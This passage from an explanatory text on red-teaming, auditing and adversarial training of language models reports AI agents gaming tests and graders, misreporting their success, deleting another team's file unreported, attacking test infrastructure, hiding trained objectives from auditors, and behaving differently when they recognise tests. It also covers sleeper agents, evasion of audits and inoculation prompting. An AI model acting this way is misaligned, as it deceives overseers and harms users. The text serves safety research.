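4. Classify the failure according to whether the system, the grader or both went wrong.
5. Repair whatever went wrong.
6. Retest on cases that played no part in the repair.

For the invoice request, the threat might be that an assistant that can read the test file but not edit it writes a function that passes all ten tests but fails on the user's own invoices. If the assistant could edit the file, the testers would need to use different cases and watch for different signs.

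Tasks with no honest solution make useful test cases because a model that passes one must have cheated. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes experiments with four frontier models on 24 variations of a simple sorting task. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the tests, sometimes even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If testers use the grader's own score to decide whether an answer is good, they will never find an answer that fools the grader. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, with three independent checks: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. When all three were compared with human review, the judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the extra tests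 added little.

But each check has gaps. Extra tests can fail an honest function that has a bug, and an edit detector can't catch stored answers. A judge can tell an honest bug from a stored answer by reading the code, but it may miss the same problems as the grader, especially if both are versions of the same model.

Once testers know whether an answer is bad, they can compare that with its score:

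| | The grader scores the bad answer low | The grader scores the bad answer high |
|---|---|---|
| The system writes the bad answer | The system is at fault, and further training should make the answer rarer | Both are at fault, and further training will make the answer more common |
| Only the testers write it | No failure | The grader is at fault, and training may lead the system to exploit this |

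The repair depends on the cell. Training the system against an uncorrected grader would reinforce the bad answers that the grader overrates.

Testers need new cases to retest a repaired system, because it may have learned to handle only the old ones. For example, an assistant that stops returning stored answers for invoices may still return them for addresses.

### Searching for cases where both fail

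*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failures in a language model and its reward model together. Its tests use harmful requests, such as asking for help with fake evidence, but its three types of failure are the same as those in the table.

An attacking model builds each request from four parts: a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one combination, a forensics expert asks for a realistic deepfake (a fabricated video) to show a jury. The attacker also writes a harmful reply and a safe one. The target model answers the request, and an AI judge rates the answer's harm from 0 to 5. Separately, the reward model scores the attacker's two replies. This tests the reward model on harmful text even when the target model refuses to write any.

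The search starts by choosing parts at random, then favours those that have worked. After a successful attack, each part's weight $w$ becomes

$$w' = \min\Big(w\,\Big(1 + 0.2\cdot\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\cdot\min\Big(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\Big)\Big),\; 0.15\Big),$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the harm rating and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. A part that contributes to the worst possible failure of one model gains 20%. If both models fail as badly as possible, it gains 40%, so the search drifts towards joint failures. The cap of 0.15 stops one successful part from taking over. ARES also raises the weight of the wider category, such as "deception and manipulation", because related parts may work too. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

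In nine hours, ARES produced 4,000 cases, with a discovery rate of 63.5%. Liang and colleagues repaired one copy of the target using cases from this adaptive search, and another using cases chosen uniformly at random. The first copy gave safe answers to 95% of requests in a standard safety benchmark, and the second to 88%, so the adaptive search seems to find cases that are more useful for repair.

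A second round of red-teaming, on the repaired system, had a discovery rate of only 4.3%. This is good evidence that the repair dealt with the kinds of failure ARES looks for, which are limited to those triggered by single, coherent text requests. Liang and colleagues say that ARES may miss failures in long conversations, and they didn't design it to cover tool use or the strings of odd characters that can disable a model's safeguards.

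The search also can't find harms that the judge misses. When three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, they agreed with all the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. That is reassuring about the cases ARES generated, but it isn't evidence about any others.

### Looking for a hidden objective

ARES's attacker searched for a kind of failure specified in advance. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was.

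The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to the documents, for example, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate and penalise advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It began to exploit the other five too, and even new ones that it read about in a news article during a conversation. It had therefore learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, which is a form of reward-seeking. Finally, the researchers trained it to hide this objective.

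Four teams then investigated the model. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other habits with the same cause.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters and training data | An internal feature linked to reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's parameters and training data | Forced openings and internal features | 11 | 31 |
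| 3 | The same, but without the tool for finding internal features | Forced openings, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not discovered | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Internal features are patterns in a network's activity that tend to appear with a particular topic. Teams 1 and 2 found them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into such patterns. A forced opening makes the model continue an answer that someone else has begun. Team 3 used one worded like a note from the model to itself about what not to mention.

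All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts they received. Access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the parameters, because Team 3 never used the parameters. Team 4 identified less than 15% of the habits. The model would have listed all 52 errors if asked about the fictional Oxford study in the documents, but Team 4 didn't know to ask about it.

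The comparison is rough, since the teams differed in size and background. The game may also have been too easy for teams with the data, because real training data may not contain documents that state a model's objective. But an outside auditor who can only talk to a model is in Team 4's position. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator, which also uncovered the objective.

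### Audits across many models

Auditing one model can't show how often audits succeed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or documents about the model, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

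An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall. One, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

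Some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the investigator find the behaviour. The investigator used them too little, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour without realising it was the one it was looking for. Good results from each tool don't guarantee a good audit, so a red team should test its whole procedure on models with known flaws.

The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but the extra tools gave almost no benefit on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

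A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. Detection might improve with a stronger investigator or a less secretive model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an AI agent audit models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

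### How often current models cheat

Testers know what cheating on a task looks like and can count it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counted cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model had to hack into a simulated computer system, within set rules, and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test.

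*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates of attempted cheating, successful or not, over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that their true rates differ. An AI monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

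More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as capability. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards couldn't replace monitoring, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one run, where AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

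In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on more ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

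GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, but small differences are not informative. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%.

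AISI's and Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable, because the tasks, the models and the definitions of cheating all differ. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much the method can affect the measured rate. In that study, 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks, and 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating when the prompt didn't forbid it. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the Cybench cybersecurity benchmark. Part of the difference arises because NIST's total includes failed runs, whereas the 37.1% is a share of successful runs only. In Kouremetis's study, strict warnings reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but four models cheated more after a warning.

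A low cheating rate can come from a secure test environment as well as from a well-behaved model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), agents could skip checks, work out answers from nearby files or tamper with the scoring. Closing some simple loopholes cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before.

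The best evidence about ordinary use comes from records of real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

### What a clean result rules out

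Suppose a model goes through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

A model that fails in more than 0.1% of uses would get through 3,000 independent trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. But if people use the model ten million times, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 failures. To rule out rates above one in ten million with the same confidence, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

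The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't repeat one another. If the 3,000 trials are 120 runs of each of 25 scenarios, and the model tends to behave the same way each time it runs a given scenario, the testers have evidence from only 25 cases. The upper bound is then about 11%.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance. Suppose developers test ten successive versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and release the first one that completes 3,000 trials without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one will is 40%. Developers should therefore report how many versions they tested.

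None of these bounds apply to a targeted search. ARES looks for requests that cause trouble, so the 63.5% it found is not the failure rate for ordinary users. For the same reason, a targeted search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate. Developers need both targeted searches, which are better at finding rare failures, and random samples of realistic cases, which are the only way to measure how common failures are.

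### Models that recognise tests

Even a large sample of tests is misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks, recognises nine tests out of ten, and never cheats on a test it recognises. Testers will measure a cheating rate of 1%, and running more trials will make them more certain of this wrong figure.

Models' ability to recognise tests already affects experiments. For example, GPT-5.5 recognised that it was being tested when Højmark and colleagues presented it with a conflict between grader and user. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed planting loopholes that a well-behaved agent would not exploit, but warned that a capable agent might recognise them as tests and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

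Recognising a test can also make a model cheat more. A model that thinks a hacking exercise is a game may assume any way of winning is allowed. In AISI's tests, models often described their cheating as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Measured rates of cheating may therefore be too high or too low.

Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by comparing runs in which it writes that it is in a test with runs in which it writes that the task is real. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* does this for Claude Opus 4. The comparison misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. Testers can also study real sessions, as Zhang did. Those sessions contain no test to recognise, but they usually have no answer key either, so it is harder to establish what the agent should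 have done.

### When the red-team score becomes a target

A red-team score is itself a proxy, so training on it can improve the score without fixing the problem. Some AuditBench models confessed their hidden behaviour in about 51% of attempts to get a confession. Sheshadri and colleagues report that stronger training against confession cut this rate to about 2%, but the models still showed the behaviour. The researchers trained the models this way to make the audits harder, but developers who measured safety by how rarely a model confesses could get the same result by accident.

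Less direct training can have a similar effect. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can solve the task honestly. If so, developers who test only on such tasks will overestimate the training's effect.

Gray Swan keeps its test cases secret so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but results can still be biased when developers use the scores to choose a model. Suppose they run a secret test of 125 independent cases on ten versions of a model and release the one that cheats least. If every version really cheats 4% of the time, the chosen version will score about 1.6% on average purely by luck, which is regressional Goodhart again. Developers can get an unbiased estimate by testing the chosen version once more on cases that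 influenced neither its training nor the choice. If they then change the model because of the result, they need new cases to test the next version.

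## Adversarial training: turning discovered failures into training data

Adversarial training searches for cases in which a model fails, trains the model on them, and then searches again. Ordinary training is bad at correcting rare failures because it minimises the average loss, where loss is a measure of how poorly the model did on one case. If the coding assistant cheats on one request in a million, that request adds almost nothing to the average and may never come up in training.

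With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, adversarial training aims for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x')\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary case, $A(x)$ is the set of cases an attacker could turn it into, and $L(\theta,x')$ is the loss on one of them. The attacker picks the case with the highest loss, and the developers adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make that loss small. For the invoice request, $A(x)$ might include every rewording of the request and every way of arranging the project folder.

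Nobody can compute this maximum for text, because there are too many possible texts. Developers instead use the worst case their red team has found, and the true worst case may be much worse. A low loss after training therefore shows only that the model withstands attacks like those it trained on.

### Repairing the system or the grader

Developers can train the assistant not to exploit a flaw in the grader, or train the grader not to reward the exploit. For the first, they return to projects where the assistant gave stored answers and train it to solve the problem properly. The grader still has the flaw, so later training against it can bring the exploit back. For the second, they show the grader stored answers and train it to score them low. This removes the reward for cheating, but an assistant that already cheats will continue until it trains on the new scores.

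For a reward model, each discovered failure becomes a new comparison. In the three-output example, the reward model gave 0.64 to the polished answer with a hidden bug and 0.62 to the correct one. The loss on a comparison that marks the correct answer as chosen starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.13 once the correct answer scores 2 points higher.

If the grader is a test program, developers have to change the program or its surroundings. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, describes training tasks in which an agent fixes a bug in a software project. The agent sometimes downloaded a version of the project that already contained the fix. The developers therefore had a separate "hack agent" look for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found none in any environment. Closing an exploit stops an agent from using it, whatever habits the agent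 has. But training may eventually produce an agent better at finding exploits than the hack agent.

### Redwood's injury experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, was an early test on language models. The researchers wanted a system that would avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejected any proposal that seemed to injure a character. The system failed if an injury got past the classifier.

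Hired contractors first wrote injurious sentences that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce more. In a third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. Contractors then needed about twice as long to find a failure:

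| Attack | Average time to fool the original classifier | Average time to fool the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The extra training didn't hurt performance on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses mostly predated the extra training.

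Ziegler and colleagues didn't claim to have reached their goal. A contractor could still beat the final classifier in under an hour. The contractors' later successes were often borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character's father was already dead. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves using different strategies, they found examples of direct injury that it missed. The doubled times therefore apply to one group of attackers, and are weaker evidence of what a more inventive group would find.

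Random testing couldn't settle the matter either. In about 100,000 sentences, the best classifier missed two injuries and the worst missed three, a difference too small to rank them by. The researchers also attributed much of the low miss rate to a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. Such a strict threshold does little harm in fiction, where many next sentences are acceptable, but it could do much more in tasks with few acceptable answers.

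### Disturbing the model's internal activity

Redwood's attackers could use only failures they could write down, but the coding assistant might cheat only in projects with a feature that no tester has thought of. Latent adversarial training addresses this by disturbing the model's activations, the numbers its network computes between input and output.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the model as two parts. The first, $f_{\theta_1}$, turns the input $x$ into activations, and the second, $g_{\theta_2}$, turns the activations into an answer. The attacker leaves the input alone and adds a disturbance $\delta$ between the two parts. If $y$ is the desired answer, the objective becomes

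$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance small. Unlike words, activations can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can calculate which direction raises the loss fastest.

Suppose the assistant cheats whenever its activations represent the idea that nobody will read the code. Disturbing the activations during an ordinary request may produce the same pattern, and training then teaches the assistant to answer properly anyway. The developers don't need to find out which real projects would produce the pattern.

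*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested the method on images, language understanding and text generation, and found that it could make models more robust to failures without any examples of inputs that cause them. In some of these experiments, however, robustness training made models more vulnerable to new kinds of failure. A disturbance may also create activations that no real input would produce, so some of the training may go into cases that can't arise. A targeted version directs the disturbance at a particular harmful behaviour. This makes better use of what developers know, but they must again decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

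### Training a reward model on answers that fool it

A reward model has its own worst cases, which are bad answers with high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write such answers. Their difficulty was to recognise a bad answer without paying people to read each one, so they used a second reward model as a check. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, the attacking model earns

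$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the second one, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives ordinary answers to the request. The constant $C$ keeps the attacker from gaining by giving an answer that scores below the threshold. If $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is 21 for an answer that gets 1 from the first model and −2 from the second, but −9 for an answer that gets 1 from both. The attacker therefore looks for answers that get a high score from the first model and a low score from the second.

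The attacks worked on three leading reward models. People compared 50 of the attacking answers per model with ordinary ones, and an attack succeeded if they preferred the ordinary answer while the reward model preferred the other:

| Reward model | A kind of bad answer it overrated | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the request | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% |
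| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% |

AI judges were less reliable. One, Llama 405B, counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as successful, perhaps because the answers fooled it too.

Bukharin and colleagues used smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters, for the repair. They paired each attacking answer with a better-than-average ordinary one, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacking answers were too similar.

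Assistants trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking began. In the simulated version of the experiment, their peak quality was only slightly higher than usual, so the main benefit is a wider safety margin for developers who don't know exactly when to stop training. The method took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

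The method can't find a bad answer that both reward models overrate. It easily catches repeated requests and missing punctuation, because each model has its own quirks. A polished answer with a hidden bug is harder to catch, since two models that learned from similar human choices may well both overrate it.

### Repairing both, in order

ARES, the automated red-teaming system from the previous section, repairs the reward model first and the language model second. The reward model trains on the harmful answers it scored too highly. The language model then trains on the requests that led it to misbehave, and the repaired reward model grades its answers. Liang and colleagues argue that the opposite order would let the faulty reward model reinforce the behaviour they want to remove. The argument is sound, though they didn't test the opposite order.

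Liang and colleagues started with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had ordinary RLHF training. It gave safe answers to 28% of requests in one red-teaming benchmark before the two-stage repair and 96% after it. Another copy went through the same two stages with 10,800 general-purpose safety comparisons instead of ARES's cases, and reached 67%. When they repaired only the language model, using 3,000 cases, it gave safe answers to 86% of requests in a second benchmark, compared with 95% for the full repair. The full repair used 4,000 cases, so repairing the reward model may not explain the whole difference.

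The repaired model also refused more harmless requests, 10% instead of 7%. Without training examples that discourage needless refusals, it refused 19%. A full run took 13 hours on eight A100 chips, including four hours for the two repairs.

### What the training may leave behind

A coding assistant that stops returning stored answers may have learned to solve problems honestly, or only to avoid stored answers in projects like those it trained on. The training loss is the same in both cases, so minimising that loss does not favour honest problem-solving.

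In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem by training models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the input, and then to misbehave. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive supervised training, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but because the researchers put it there, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

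*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later reported a milder form that nobody had planted on purpose. The researchers studied models with emergent misalignment, whose training on insecure code had led them to misbehave in unrelated conversations. On standard test questions, mixing good examples into the training data seemed to prevent this. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was 22.3%.

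Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned with the Python format, which the standard test would have missed. Neither remedy used failures found by a deliberate search, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial training. It suggests that developers should retest a repaired model on cases that resemble its original bad training data as well as on entirely new ones.

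*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that penalising visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide it.

### Permitting the exploit during training

Sometimes developers know that a grader rewards cheating but have no practical way to fix it. With inoculation prompting, they change the instructions instead. During training, they tell the model that the exploit is allowed, or even ask for it. For the coding assistant, they might write that only the visible tests matter. After training, they remove the instruction and hope the model stops cheating.

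Two groups introduced the method in 2025, in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that it works by making the bad examples less surprising. Training changes a model more when the model assigns the example a low probability. In a choice between two answers, the push towards the one in the example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that answer. If the model would cheat 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, the instruction cuts $1-p$ from 0.99 to 0.10. Training on the example then changes the model much less, so its behaviour elsewhere is less likely to change.

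The instruction also makes cheating something the prompt allows. Without it, the model learns to cheat against the developers' wishes, and this may carry over into other kinds of bad conduct.

Tan and colleagues first showed the effect with harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. After training, the model answered in English when it wasn't given the instruction, but still often used capitals. They then trained models on insecure code with an instruction that called the model malicious and evil. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often contained a subtle error, also worked. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction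 matters.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) addressed reward hacking directly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model only on programs that gave a stored answer to the visible test. Under two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It had apparently learned from the bad examples how to follow instructions and write valid code, without learning as much of the cheating.

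Instructions that made a model misbehave more before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Developers can use this to choose an instruction, but small changes in wording can make it much less effective. In a test of whether models agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Some models also refuse harmful instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to produce the bad behaviour they described, possibly for this reason.

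### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

These experiments trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, and telling it that it may cheat can lead it to cheat sooner. In Anthropic's production-training study, inoculation nevertheless limited the spread of misbehaviour, but outside attempts to replicate this result have had mixed success.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that only cheating earned a reward. Models trained without inoculation learned to cheat and became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in invented scenarios. Models trained with inoculation also learned to cheat, but in those scenarios they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another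 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

Training on a version of the problems without the loopholes also kept misalignment low, and those models didn't learn to cheat. Fixing the grader is therefore the better choice when developers can do it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents or the prompts. A model's stated approval of an exploit is therefore a poor predictor of how learning that exploit will change it.

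### When the behaviour returns

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time during training with an inoculation prompt, and almost never after the prompt was removed. Developers want this result, but the models behave well only as long as nothing in their input resembles the prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the resemblance can be slight. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that could make it adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction. They did so nearly every time when given the training instruction, and some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

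The problem was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written itself, as it would in reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately false trivia answers, it gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite instructions, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the exact training instruction. That figure was 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. Other models benefited less consistently from training on their own answers.

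One improvement is to also show the model good behaviour under ordinary instructions. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of examples that contained no bad behaviour, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for anything bad. Across six set-ups, the models kept more of the useful behaviour that the data also taught. They also showed the bad behaviour less often when nobody requested it, though a user could still get it by asking. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones brought back much of the bad behaviour, while the opposite mistake did little harm.

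If a model is inoculated with an English instruction, anyone who types that instruction after release may trigger the misaligned behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with an invented word that has its own entry in the model's vocabulary, then delete the entry before release. They trained one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on reckless advice about extreme sports. After inoculation with an English instruction and clean examples, typing that instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% after inoculation with the invented word.

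The invented word also worked for reward hacking, but not for sycophancy or harassment. An attacker with access to the parameters could find strange strings of text that brought back part of the reckless behaviour on two of three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method stops ordinary input from triggering the behaviour but doesn't delete it.

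## Causal scrubbing: testing an explanation of what a model responds to

Developers who have repaired a grader want to know what it now responds to. Suppose a reward model scores a coding assistant's answers, each of which includes a log of the test run. After retraining, it ranks the correct answer higher in every pair the red team has collected. It may have learned to recognise correct code, or it may respond only to a log that shows passing tests, or even just to the word "passed". All three explanations predict the same rankings as long as correct answers pass, incorrect answers fail and the logs are accurate. Their predictions differ for forged logs and for code that simply stores the answers the tests expect, and an assistant in training might discover these tricks before the testers think of them.

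Testers who already suspect the problem can write such answers themselves. Another approach is to look inside the network and explain what its parts compute. A plausible explanation can still be wrong, so it needs to be tested. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a test in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. They replace internal values that should not matter if the explanation is right, then check whether the network performs as well as before.

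### How the method works

Researchers first choose a set of inputs and a quantity to explain, usually the network's average loss on those inputs. They then draw two graphs. The first, $G$, shows the network's actual computation. Its nodes are calculations, and an arrow runs from each calculation to those that use its result. The second, $I$, is the explanation, and its nodes are features a person can understand, such as whether the tests pass. The researchers match each node of $I$ to a node of $G$, and each arrow in $I$ must have a counterpart in $G$. If the explanation is correct, any part of $G$ without a match is unimportant.

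Redwood Research illustrates this with a network whose input includes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, part D computes whether either check succeeded, and part C is unimportant. Suppose the network is processing (5, 6, 7). The researchers can give it part A's activations from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can't use part B's activations from that input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. Part C's activations can come from any input.

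The full procedure makes all such replacements at once:

1. Pick a reference input at random and note its correct label.
2. Start at the network's output and work backwards. For each important part that feeds into it, pick a random input that has the same value of the matching feature.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into that one, using the newly picked input as the reference, and continue back to the start of the network.
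4. Give the unimportant parts activations from an unrelated random input.
5. Run the network on this mixture and compute the loss against the label from step 1.

The researchers average the loss over many reference inputs. If the explanation is right, the mixture preserves all the information that matters, so the loss should stay about the same.

Earlier tests often set a part's activations to zero or to their average. Chan and colleagues object that the network may never produce such values in normal operation, so they could make it fail even if the part carries no relevant information. Activations from another real input have normal values but no connection to the current input.

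### The share of performance recovered

To turn the result into a score, researchers compare three losses:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

$L_{\text{intact}}$ is the normal network's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the replacements ignore the explanation's features. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that it raised the average loss as much as random replacement did. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction.

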